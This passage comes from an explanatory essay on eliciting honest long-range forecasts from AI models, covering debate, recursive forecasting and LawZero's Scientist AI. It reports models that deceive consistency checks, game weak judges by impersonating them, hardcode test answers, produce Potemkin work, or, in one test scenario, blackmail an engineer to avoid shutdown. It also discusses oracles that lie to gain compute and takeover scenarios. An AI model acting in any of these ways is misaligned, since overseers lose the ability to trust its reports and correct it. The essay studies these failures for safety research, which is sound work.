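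A dishonest model could also pass consistency tests. Suppose it computes probabilities of 0.3 if the product is released and 0.1 if it is not, but reports 0.12 and 0.1, with an overall figure of 0.11. The reported numbers are consistent with each other. Fluri and colleagues hoped that consistency tests might expose lies, assuming that a system can be consistent more easily when it tells the truth. This is plausible for lies made up on the spot, particularly if the system cannot see its answers in other sessions. But a system that always answers as if the product barely affected jobs can stay consistent without remembering its earlier answers.

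The tests also assume that asking a question does not change what happens. The managers may cancel the release because of what the model tells them, which would make its 0.5 probability of a release wrong. Fluri and colleagues point out that such a forecast has to remain accurate after people have heard it, and that more than one probability may meet this condition. Their method does not handle these cases.

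### Two systems before a weaker judge

A consistency test only compares a model's answers with each other, while debate gives another AI system a reason to look for the model's mistakes. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue for different answers in short statements, with a person judging which system gave the most true and useful information. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose.

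The judge may not need to understand the whole subject. In a dispute over a large piece of software, the debaters might narrow their disagreement to which version of a library the program uses, and the judge can look that up.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment on debate. Judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote from it, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. AI judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

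Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested debate on mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat "consultancy", in which a single AI system argues for an answer assigned at random, but on these tasks it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Part of the earlier success therefore came from giving the judges access to the story.

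### What the newest experiments found

People's own beliefs make it harder for them to judge a debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views judged claims about COVID-19. Debate still raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time, lowered it by 1.3%.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on scientific and technological subjects that few of them knew well. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, with three turns each and about 100 words a turn. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Guessing between the two statements would give 50%. A weighted vote of the judges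 was 65.3% accurate.

Debate helped AI judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though chance could explain that drop.

Debaters can also win with tricks. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some versions, one side used jargon, padding, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to bias how judges read the rest. With the same evidence, these tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect might be smaller with ordinary debaters, though it might be larger with debaters trained to win.

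A critic may be enough to help a judge, without a full debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem and another said whether it agreed. In three of five pairings of debaters and judges, the critic helped the judge tell right answers from wrong ones, mainly by stopping it from accepting wrong ones. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked the criticisms instead of just summarising them. One critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds brought no measurable improvement. These conditions are tentative because the study tested only five pairings.

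Debate could also change what a model learns. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind team trained a model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers included comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When a critic was trained alongside the model, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with 77.3% for a model rewarded on the true answers.

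The critic also learned bad habits. It won almost every time by writing at great length, until the researchers limited how much it could write. Late in training it rarely conceded, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, rather like the watchdogs in Christiano's story, which always find something to be alarmed about. The judge could at least check the criticisms against the mathematics, but a judge of a forecast about 2036 has much less to check them against.

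### A false case with no visible flaw

Even an honest, capable critic can lose to a false argument if nobody can find the mistake in it. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported this problem after testing debate with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build what they called an obfuscated argument, which has a fatal error that is very hard to find.

Suppose an argument that employment will not fall has 50 steps, about wages, retraining, new kinds of work and so on, and one of them is false. The opponent can tell that the conclusion is wrong but not which step is false. If it challenges a step at random, the judge will find nothing wrong 98% of the time. After a few failed challenges, the judge may reasonably conclude that the argument is sound.

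*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the opponent does not have to find the false step. A "prover" breaks its claim into smaller claims, and an "estimator" gives each one a probability. The prover must then pick one probability to dispute and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on the disputed claim until they reach one the judge can settle. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of the error and loses if it was wrong.

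In the example, the estimator can give each step a probability of 0.98. If the steps are independent and the conclusion needs all of them, it can give the conclusion

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

The prover's opponent has rejected the argument without identifying the flaw. If the prover cannot locate the flaw either, its challenges do no better than chance, and on average it gains nothing by lying.

But an honest argument with 50 true steps could look the same. If the estimator gave each step a probability of 0.98 instead of 1, each error would be too small for the prover to exploit, but the conclusion would still come out at 0.36. The guarantee that an honest prover can win therefore holds only for "stable" arguments, whose conclusions do not depend on small changes in the probabilities of their parts. Independent evidence can make an argument stable. If a conclusion needs only five of nine independent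 findings to hold, and each has a probability of 0.8, the conclusion has a probability of 0.98. Lowering each finding's probability to 0.75 reduces the conclusion's only to 0.95.

Where no stable argument exists, the method rejects true claims along with false ones. Beth Barnes, who had described the original problem, admired the mathematics but did not think it solved her examples. She had wanted a way to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones rather than a rule for distrusting both. In the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving added that the prover and estimator must know roughly the same things, since a much stronger prover could hide flaws from the estimator. He also agreed that consistently biased human judges are a big issue.

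A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem, which came from the original definition of stability. An early attempt to use the theory failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on reading questions, and the systems learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or stopped giving useful information. Their models had about a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about what larger models would learn.

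### What debate can do for a forecast

None of these experiments used forecasts. The debaters could quote a story, check a calculation or run a program, and a right answer already existed. If two systems argue over whether employment will fall by 2036, no document can settle the question. And because a forecast of 0.7 is a probability rather than a yes or no, the debaters would have to argue over whether it was too high or too low.

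*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports the closest experiment, which used subjective questions whose answers neither the judge nor the debaters could look up. The models argued more persuasively for positions they already held, which might help a judge find out what a model believes, but not whether the belief is true. But when judges compared the arguments in pairs, they rated those that contradicted the model's own beliefs as higher in quality.

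Debate should still help with the facts behind a forecast. An opponent can point out a false employment statistic or a study that the model misread. It can also add considerations that the model left out. In the earlier example of twelve equally strong considerations, a reader who saw four against a fall and two in favour ended up with a probability of 0.2. If each side in a debate presents all six considerations on its side, she returns to 0.5. But two copies of one model may both overlook the same consideration.

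After that, the dispute is about judgments such as whether companies that need fewer accountants will hire other people instead. A developer could test how well judges handle these by staging debates on questions that resolve within a few months and comparing the judges' Brier scores before and after hearing the debates. Better scores afterward would support using debate to forecast next year's employment figures, but would be weaker evidence for using it to forecast those of 2036.

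### Reading only the number

The simplest precaution is for the managers to read only the probability, so that the three-page argument can't persuade them. Skipping the argument would also make it little harder for them to judge the forecast's accuracy, because ratings of written reasons barely correlated with the accuracy of individual forecasts in the tournament that Karvetski and colleagues studied.

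People can still give a number too much weight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people made pretrial decisions from a case file, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score pulled their judgments towards it without making their decisions more accurate. The managers could write down their own estimate before looking at the model's, then use the model's record on resolved questions to decide how far to adjust it, but they have no such record for ten-year forecasts.

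Hiding the argument from the managers also doesn't change how the model was trained. If raters rewarded persuasive reports, the model may have learned to choose numbers that are easy to defend. The developer could remove the reward for good writing by showing raters only the number, but the raters could then compare it only with their own guesses.

Without reading the argument, the managers also could not tell whether the forecast relied on a false statistic, a misunderstanding about which product they meant, or an assumption that they would release only if their rivals did. They would not learn why the model predicted job losses, which they would need to know to design a safer release. The managers could have someone else read the three pages, check the facts and report only the errors. The argument might persuade that person too, but they would have no part in deciding whether to launch.

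## Rewarding distant forecasts in short steps: Redwood Research's proposal

Consistency tests and debate can find faults in a forecast after the model has made it. A developer could also change the rewards in a way that encourages accuracy even on questions that resolve long after the model answers. *Recursive forecasting*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in April 2026, proposes replacing one distant forecast with a chain of short-term ones, each of which the developer can score soon after the model gives it. The proposal is theoretical and includes no experiments.

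### A model that forecasts well for a month

The proposal begins with an imagined model called Requiem. By August 2032 its users have relied on it for several months. Its forecasts one and two weeks ahead are excellent, and its one-month forecasts are noticeably better than those of the best human superforecasters. The users then ask who will win the presidential election in November. Requiem's answer is more polished and compelling than its short-range forecasts, which are usually dry and hedged. But in the following weeks events do not go the way its reasoning suggested, even on intermediate questions it should have been able to answer. By October the users have seen the same pattern on several distant questions.

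Requiem's training caused this. Its developer always gave the reward soon after the answer. If a question resolved within about a month, the reward depended on what had happened. For longer-range questions, a reward model scored the answer immediately. Requiem therefore learned to forecast accurately up to about a month ahead, and to answer longer-range questions in ways that the reward model scored highly.

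In the story, Requiem is largely capable of forecasting the election, but its training never gave it an incentive to do so. A developer who saw only the bad forecast might conclude that three months was too far ahead for any model.

### Systems that care about the next score

Redwood Research designed the method for "myopic fitness-seekers", AIs that care only about being graded well soon after they answer. Its *Fitness-Seekers*, from January 2026, introduced the broader category because a trained system might care about something close to reward, such as being the model that the company deploys, instead of reward itself.

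Current systems already show some of this behaviour. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* mentions models that write the expected test answers into their code, train on the test data or play down problems in their work. It predicts that many score-seekers will be short-sighted, because an action's reward in training only ever depended on its fairly immediate results.

A score-seeker can look obedient, since doing what people ask usually scores well. If the managers of the accounts-software company asked it about employment in 2036, it would give the answer it expected to score best this month, with no wish to deceive them.

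Nobody knows how common such systems will be. According to *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, systems that seek reward on the current training task are the most likely kind, but it is moderately likely that developers will get systems that care about later rewards and protect that goal during training. The method would also fail on a short-sighted system that cared about pleasing its users instead of about its score. The story leaves open which kind Requiem is.

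### The election in three steps

To forecast the election by the new method, the developer asks three questions a month apart.

| Date | Question for the model | What the developer compares the answer with |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | What will you forecast on 7 September about your October forecast? | The September answer |
| 7 September | What will you forecast on 7 October about the election? | The October answer |
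| 7 October | Who will win the election? | The result, on 7 November |

The system receives a score for each answer within a month, which is soon enough to influence a short-sighted system. The argument that it should aim at the truth in August works backward from October, when the developer scores the forecast against the result. Under a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, the system gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns.

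In September, the model has to predict that October answer. Suppose it sees an even chance that the next month's polls will favour a certain candidate. If they do, it will give her a 0.8 probability of winning in October, and otherwise 0.4. Her probability of winning, as things stand in September, is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

If the model reports 0.6, its answer will be 0.2 away from the October forecast whichever way the polls go, for a squared error of 0.04. Reporting 0.7 would produce a squared error of 0.01 or 0.09, which averages 0.05. The model's best prediction of its later forecast is therefore its current probability. If it expected its forecast to rise on average, it would already have a reason to raise it. The same reasoning applies in August, so the model should report its honest probability then too, even though the election result isn't used to calculate its August score.

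The model might expect its later self to make a mistake. Redwood Research argues that the later self has a reason to avoid the mistake, because it would lose points. This assumes that the later self is equally able to spot the mistake. If the August model could predict that the October model would always exaggerate, it would score best by matching the exaggeration. The developer explains the whole scheme to the model, including why honest forecasting is its best strategy, so that the model can expect honest answers from its later selves.

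The comparison with the election result ties the forecasts to what actually happens. Without it, the model could answer 0.5 every month and earn a perfect score each time.

A commenter on *Higher order forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested the same idea for human forecasters, who may lose interest in a question that won't resolve until 2050. Each year, they would predict the next year's forecast, until the outcome is known. Another commenter replied that ordinary prediction markets should already work this way, because a trader who expects the price to rise next week can buy now and sell then. Markets also show the danger, because traders can profit for a long time from a price that everybody expects to rise for no good reason.

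### What the method borrows from temporal difference learning

Recursive forecasting closely resembles temporal difference learning, an established way of training a program to estimate how well things will turn out. The program compares each estimate with its own next one, instead of waiting for the end. The rule for updating the estimate is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ].

Here s is the current situation, s′ is the next one, r is any reward that arrives between them, and V is the program's estimate of how good a situation is. The discount rate γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and the learning rate α sets how far each comparison moves the estimate.

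In the election example, V(s) is the August forecast and V(s′) is the September one. No result arrives between them, so r is 0, and later results count in full, so γ is 1. The rule moves the August forecast part of the way towards the September one. If the forecasts were 0.50 and 0.60 and α were 0.1, training would adjust the model towards forecasting 0.51 in a similar situation. The September forecast is a useful target because it uses another month of polls, and perhaps because the developer has improved the model in the meantime.

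Temporal difference learning is meant to teach a program to predict, whereas Redwood Research assumes the model can already forecast and wants to give it a reason to do so. The method might therefore work fairly well before any training, as soon as the model understands how the developer will score it. If the model is not yet a good forecaster, the training should also improve its skill.

One commenter on the proposal found the resemblance worrying. People interested in safety value short-sighted systems because they don't plan far ahead, and the commenter saw the method as a way to build a far-sighted system out of a short-sighted one. A chain of forecasts isn't a plan, but a developer could turn it into one by training a second system to choose whatever actions the forecaster rated best.

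Redwood Research itself warns against this use. A system trained to produce good forecasts could learn to tamper with the measurements that decide them. It could also try thousands of plans during training and find the ones that the forecaster overrates. That risk is much smaller for the managers, because they would compare only two options. Redwood Research adds that rewards based on long-term results could make it easier for outsiders to manipulate an AI with promises of later reward, and it advises developers not to make such rewards the majority of the AI's incentives.

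### How a small bias grows along the chain

Suppose that the model gains slightly from giving optimistic answers as well as from accurate ones. Redwood Research represents this as a bonus proportional to the probability p that the model reports. If m is the forecast it expects to give next time and b is the size of the bonus, it chooses p to maximise

−(p − m)² + bp.

The maximum is at p = m + b/2, so a bonus of 0.04 raises every answer by 0.02. If the candidate's honest probability is 0.60, the model reports 0.62 in October. In September it reports 0.64, which is 0.02 above the expected October answer. In August, the third step back, it reports 0.66, which is 0.06 above the honest probability.

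Under a logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, the bias grows exponentially, but for unlikely events it is smaller than under the Brier score. A bonus that moved a forecast near 0.5 by 0.02 would raise the odds by about 8% at each step. After ten steps, an honest forecast of 1% would become about 2%, while adding 0.02 ten times under the Brier score would turn it into 21%.

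Other errors do not build up. If the model knows little about elections, its ignorance makes the forecast worse only once, however many steps the chain has. The same is true if the model is biased toward predicting a particular outcome rather than shading every answer.

Training can correct the accumulated bias because the bias makes earlier answers consistently higher than later ones. The August answer of 0.66, for example, is 0.02 higher than the September answer of 0.64. On a single question, a month of news would hide a difference this small. Suppose news typically moves a forecast by 0.2 in a month. Over 400 independent questions, these random movements would mostly cancel, leaving an uncertainty of about 0.01 in the average, so a consistent excess of 0.02 would begin to stand out. Each such error lowers the model's score, so training pushes the answers down. Redwood Research expects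 this to work quickly, but says the result depends on how strong the bias was and how efficient the training is.

Comparing forecasts with each other cannot remove all of the bias. If the August and September answers both fell to the October answer of 0.62, all three would agree but still be 0.02 too high. Only election results can reveal this remaining error, though the developer could learn about it from other questions that resolve within a month.

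### Whether the model believes the promise

The model also has to believe that the developer will score it as promised. If it thinks the question is a test that will never affect its training, it may go back to writing whatever it thinks a grader would like. Redwood Research thinks this could be a serious problem for developers who don't have a record of keeping their word to AI systems. It suggests the method might work almost as well if the model expects a reward only some of the time.

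That depends on what the model expects the rest of the time. If it expects no score at all, honest answers are still its best choice. But suppose that it sees a 10% chance that a judge who likes the answer 0.9 will grade it instead, with a penalty for squared distance from that figure. With an honest probability of 0.6, its best October answer is

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.63.

In September it expects the 0.63 and reports about 0.66, and in August it reports 0.68. Each step moves the report a tenth of the remaining distance towards the judge's favourite answer. The shift is modest over three steps, but at the start of a 120-step chain the model would report almost exactly 0.9. Even if it trusted the promise 99% of the time, it would report 0.81 at that point. Very long chains therefore need nearly complete trust, or enough real training for the model to learn that the promised scores arrive.

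Redwood Research recommends that developers reserve part of the prompt for statements about rewards and never lie there. Future models will probably keep learning while they work, so they would find out if a developer started lying there after training had taught them to trust that part.

### Who controls the final measurement

The proposal also requires people to control the rewards until the last step. Suppose a developer asks for the probability that AI systems will take over. AI systems that took over could also control the final score, so the model may give whatever answer it expects them to reward. This could distort the whole chain, because each forecast predicts the next one.

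Redwood Research therefore suggests using the method mainly for events that will resolve well before any takeover. The developer could instead ask about early signs of a takeover, such as the failure of safeguards meant to contain AI systems. Measuring these signs just before a takeover would be too late, because the last forecaster in the chain might still expect to collect its reward after the takeover.

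People can control the reward and still measure the wrong thing. In another of the proposal's examples, a developer asks which technique for detecting misaligned AI will work best, and plans to decide by testing each one on models that researchers have deliberately given hidden flaws. The forecaster then has a reason to recommend a technique that works on those models, even if it would miss real misalignment. Redwood Research calls work that is good only where people will check it "Potemkin work", and considers it a particular danger in safety research, where much is hard to check.

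The method also works best if publishing a forecast doesn't change the outcome. Self-fulfilling forecasts are a problem for every forecasting scheme, and recursive forecasting doesn't solve this problem.

### A chain that ends in 2036

In December 2026, the managers could ask their model to predict the probability it will give in January 2027 for a fall in employment by 2036. With monthly steps, the chain would have 120 links. The developer could score the first answer in January, so it could start training the model on a ten-year question almost at once.

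But the January score would measure agreement with a later forecast, one based on only one more month of employment data. If both forecasts relied on the same mistaken assumption, they would agree and both score well. Employment reports might expose the mistake over the following years, but too late for the managers' decision. The final comparison with the actual outcome still has to wait until 2036.

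A bias of 0.02 per step would also ruin a chain this long, because it would push an honest forecast of 0.4 to certainty within 30 steps. To keep the total bias below 0.06, the developer would have to reduce it to less than 0.0005 per step. With yearly steps, the bias would be added only ten times, but a system that optimizes only for the next month would not respond to a score that arrives in a year.

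The chain also has no outcome at its end for whichever option the managers reject.

Another commenter suggested a simpler way to reward accuracy over longer periods. The developer could train the model on past events that its training text does not cover. Starting from a collection of text that ends in 2022 would give several years of such events.

This looks like the better remedy for Requiem's problem because it would let the developer reward three-month forecasts directly. But such training shares the weaknesses of tests on past events, including leaked answers and a shortage of ten-year questions. A score-seeker might also learn to recognise practice questions and be accurate only on those. Recursive forecasting has an advantage here because the model expects a score within a month even on a real question about 2036.

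### Whether trained honesty carries over

Developers wouldn't need such schemes if a model that learned to be honest on questions they can check stayed honest on questions they can't. The best evidence that good behaviour can spread in this way comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, including one where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

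They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much text.

Training on quite different examples produced the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth of the text. In these examples, a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave careful advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote them to fit the constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

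Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably, none of which were written to match the tests. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. What a model learns from giving advice or reading stories can therefore change what it does when it acts for itself.

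Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), a colleague at Anthropic, was less encouraging, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are partly compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues had also found that training on cases like the test improved the test score without improving the results of separate audits. Their successes show that some kinds of training generalize widely, but Lindsey's judgment suggests that a developer should not assume it has found one of them.

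None of this work tested forecasts. This matters because a grader can see in a transcript whether the model tried to blackmail somebody, but can't see from a forecast of 0.5 that the model's own computation supported 0.7. Kutasov and colleagues also found that a trained model gave different answers depending on whether they asked what Claude believed or what the model itself believed. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its scores when training rewards this, as Requiem's training did by rewarding impressive answers about distant events.

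Evidence from other measurable failures has the same limit. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI systems devise training methods to mitigate ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark not used in the search, in longer conversations and on larger models. But Chen and colleagues chose these problems because public benchmarks can measure success on them. They distinguished them from tasks such as getting a model to reveal what it knows, where people may fail to notice a mistake.

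Unreported estimates may also be getting harder to detect from the model's written reasoning. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

A developer could test whether honesty carries over from short forecasts to longer ones. It could reward a model for accuracy only on questions that resolve within a month, then ask it hundreds of questions about the next six months, once directly and once as the start of a chain. If the chained answers were more accurate, the model could probably have given better direct forecasts. If the two were equally accurate, that would be a hopeful sign, but a weak one for the managers' purposes, because the model might have predicted that the developer would check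 its six-month forecasts. It would have much less reason to predict a check on a forecast about 2036.

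## A predictor with no goals: LawZero's Scientist AI

Redwood Research's method gives a system that seeks a high score a reason to forecast honestly. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award in 2018, would rather build a system that has no preference about how people respond to its answers. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* LawZero's design is called Scientist AI. Its core component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true.

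The managers would enter the statement "Employment will be lower in 2036 than in 2026" once for each of their two options, and the Predictor would return a probability each time instead of advice. Nobody would rate its answers, unlike an obedient assistant's, so its training would not reward it for telling managers what they like to hear.

### Oracles with a motive

The proposal revives an older idea, "oracle" AI, which only answers questions and so might be safer than AI that acts. Much of the earlier work assumed that a superintelligent oracle already existed and focused on how to contain it.

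In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk, Bengio explained why rewarding an oracle only for being right would not make it safe. A system whose goal is to be right as often as possible could lie today so that people give it more computing power, or act to make the world easier to predict. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares such a system to a footballer who predicts that his team will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. LawZero intends the Predictor to have the footballer's knowledge of the match but no interest in making the prediction come true.

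### Separating facts from what people said

LawZero would train the Predictor on much the same text as other developers use, but would label it first. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls this step contextualisation. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems go into the training data as facts. Almost everything else goes in as a "communication act", a record that a certain source said something at a certain time. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward becomes the true statement that the Society made this claim in 2025.

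The Predictor then has to explain why each source said what it did. Whenever a record contains a claim, one possible explanation must be that the claim is true, and the Predictor has to give that explanation a probability. Suppose a software company says that accounting software has created more jobs than it destroyed. The Predictor starts at 0.5 and estimates that the company would say this with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.8 if it were false. Its new probability is

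(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

The statement barely matters, because the company would probably have made it whether or not it was true. If it had come from a statistics office that would make it with probability 0.9 if true and 0.1 if false, the probability that it is true would be 0.9.

People can later write a question as a statement in the form reserved for verified facts. The Predictor should then report how likely that statement is to be true, whereas a language model trained to imitate text answers as a person might. The verified facts come mostly from mathematics, programming and science. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that they serve mainly to teach the system this form of statement, which it must then apply to subjects such as politics and psychology, where almost all the data are things people said.

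### What the Predictor is trained to approximate

The calculation above is a small example of a Bayesian posterior, the probability that remains after someone has updated a starting belief on the evidence. For a statement y, conditions x and a dataset D, the Predictor's target is

P(y | x, D).

The starting beliefs cover a huge range of causal models of the world and favour those with short descriptions. Models that explain the data better gain weight, and the target is the weighted average of all the models' predictions. No computer could calculate this average exactly, so a neural network learns to approximate it. A second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements relevant to the question, such as "Companies that need fewer accountants hire other staff", and the Predictor estimates how probable each one is.

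Bengio and colleagues call a system honest if it reports its approximation of this posterior regardless of the answer's effects. Such a system can still be wrong if it has too little data or poor starting beliefs. The researchers require a training score that is zero only when every answer matches the posterior. They specify what the labelling step must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it.

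### Keeping consequences out of training

The Predictor learns from a fixed set of past records. Under a rule LawZero calls consequence invariance, the developer may not reward it, adjust it or choose between saved versions of it based on what happened after people read its answers, or on what anyone expects to happen. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of a tax, a product or its own answers, because the rule only forbids rewarding it for causing them.

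The dataset for a new Predictor can include later events, like any other records. But the rule excludes Redwood Research's method, which scores an early forecast against a later one, because the early forecast may influence the later one. The rule also stops the developer from keeping whichever version has the best record on live questions. Customers could still select predictors this way by buying the one with the best record, and a predictor that made its own forecasts come true would have an excellent record.

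Bengio and colleagues define the rule mathematically by imagining a swap between futures that looked equally likely beforehand, such as heads and tails on a coin not yet tossed, with the past left unchanged. Training must treat the swapped and unswapped versions alike, so a developer who rewarded the Predictor whenever the coin landed heads would break the rule. Bengio and colleagues admit that compliance is hard to verify from a system's behaviour. The rule also gives no protection where the possible futures lack this symmetry.

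### What the safety argument concludes

Before the system releases an answer, ordinary computer code uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the answer. If releasing the answer would raise that probability too much, the user gets no prediction. In LawZero's example, someone asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work, but also a 30% chance that giving this answer would lead to harm, so the code withholds it. This design treats withholding an answer as the safe choice, but the managers would still have to decide about their launch with less information.

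A Predictor with a hidden goal could defeat the check by underestimating harm. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argues that such systems are extremely rare, using the board game Go as an analogy. If only one move in 100 is good enough at each turn and a game takes 100 moves, the chance of playing well throughout at random is

0.01¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰.

Serious harm, in the same way, would usually take many wrong answers that all fit one plan.

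Programs do win at Go, however, because training rewarded them for winning. The safety argument therefore also has to show that training doesn't push the Predictor towards danger. The main theorem combines the two requirements:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

If randomly initialised networks were sorted into groups with similar training scores, R would be the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in 1,000. If C were a million instead, the upper limit would be 1, so the theorem would not rule out any probability.

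Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the errors have to be coordinated. For a mental-health chatbot that could harm 100 users over 100 critical turns each, they multiply 10,000 error probabilities of 0.01 and get 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call the calculation illustrative, and the theorem does not depend on it. The multiplication assumes independent errors, but a single bias could cause all of them. For example, a network that always underrates the danger of flattery might make all 10,000 errors, so R would depend on how common that bias is. Bengio and colleagues also expect C to be small, because training contains no information about consequences and so could favour dangerous networks only by accident.

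Nobody can calculate R or C directly. Researchers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous networks with similar training scores, but failing to find them would not prove the claim. The argument also assumes that nobody has rigged the data and that the system would be safe if the Predictor matched the posterior exactly.

Even if all this holds, the theorem covers only goals that arise inside the Predictor. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse or errors caused by too little data, and such errors are probably the most likely reason for a bad forecast about 2036.

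### What LawZero has built

LawZero has not reported testing a trained Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety paper in July, mentions experiments to test its assumptions but gives no results. In November, LawZero's *Research* page listed only one experiment, which showed that existing language models can detect when someone has disturbed their internal computations.

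Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero plans to train a rough early version soon. It wants to train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same data. It also wants to retrain larger existing models with the new method, which would be cheaper but would lose the mathematical guarantee.

Measuring how this affects a model's abilities has been difficult. LawZero found that most openly available models score lower on benchmarks after a little further training on any data, and Bengio suspects that their developers fitted them too closely to the tests.

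### When a forecast makes itself true

A system with no goals can still change the world through its answers. Suppose depositors trust an AI forecaster so much that its published forecast determines whether they panic. If the forecaster puts the probability of a bank run below 0.5, the real probability is 0.05, and otherwise it is 0.95.

| Published forecast | Probability of a run | Expected Brier score |
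|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |

Forecasts that the bank has a 0.05 or a 0.95 probability of failing are both accurate because both are self-fulfilling. The higher forecast will probably cause the bank to fail and the lower one won't, but they have the same expected score, so even a proper scoring rule gives the forecaster no reason to prefer either.

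The problem would be worse if a panic raised the probability of a run to 0.99. A forecast of 0.99 would then have an expected score of 0.0099, much better than 0.0475. A system that learned from the results of its published forecasts would do best by causing the run, because a near-certain disaster is easier to predict than a calm market with some remaining risk.

Sometimes no published forecast can be accurate. Suppose a bank run has a probability of 0.8 unless the central bank steps in, which cuts it to 0.2, and the central bank steps in whenever the published forecast is 0.5 or more. Publishing 0.8 then lowers the probability to 0.2, while publishing 0.2 leaves it at 0.8. The most accurate forecast is 0.5, which is still 0.3 too high.

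### Forecasts that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong, who devised the example of the billionaire's valet, proposed a remedy with Xavier O'Rorke in 2017. A random device occasionally hides the oracle's answer before anyone sees it, and the oracle is scored only on the hidden answers. Its best answer is therefore a counterfactual forecast, the probability of a bank run if nobody reads its answer. Frightening depositors doesn't improve its score, because the answers they read aren't scored.

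The forecast can still do damage once people read it. If the probability of a bank run without any forecast were 0.6, the oracle would output 0.6, and publishing that figure would raise the probability to 0.95.

Training also becomes slow. If the device hid one answer in 100, the oracle would learn only from that one, and a hidden forecast about 2036 would have to stay hidden for ten years before anyone could score it.

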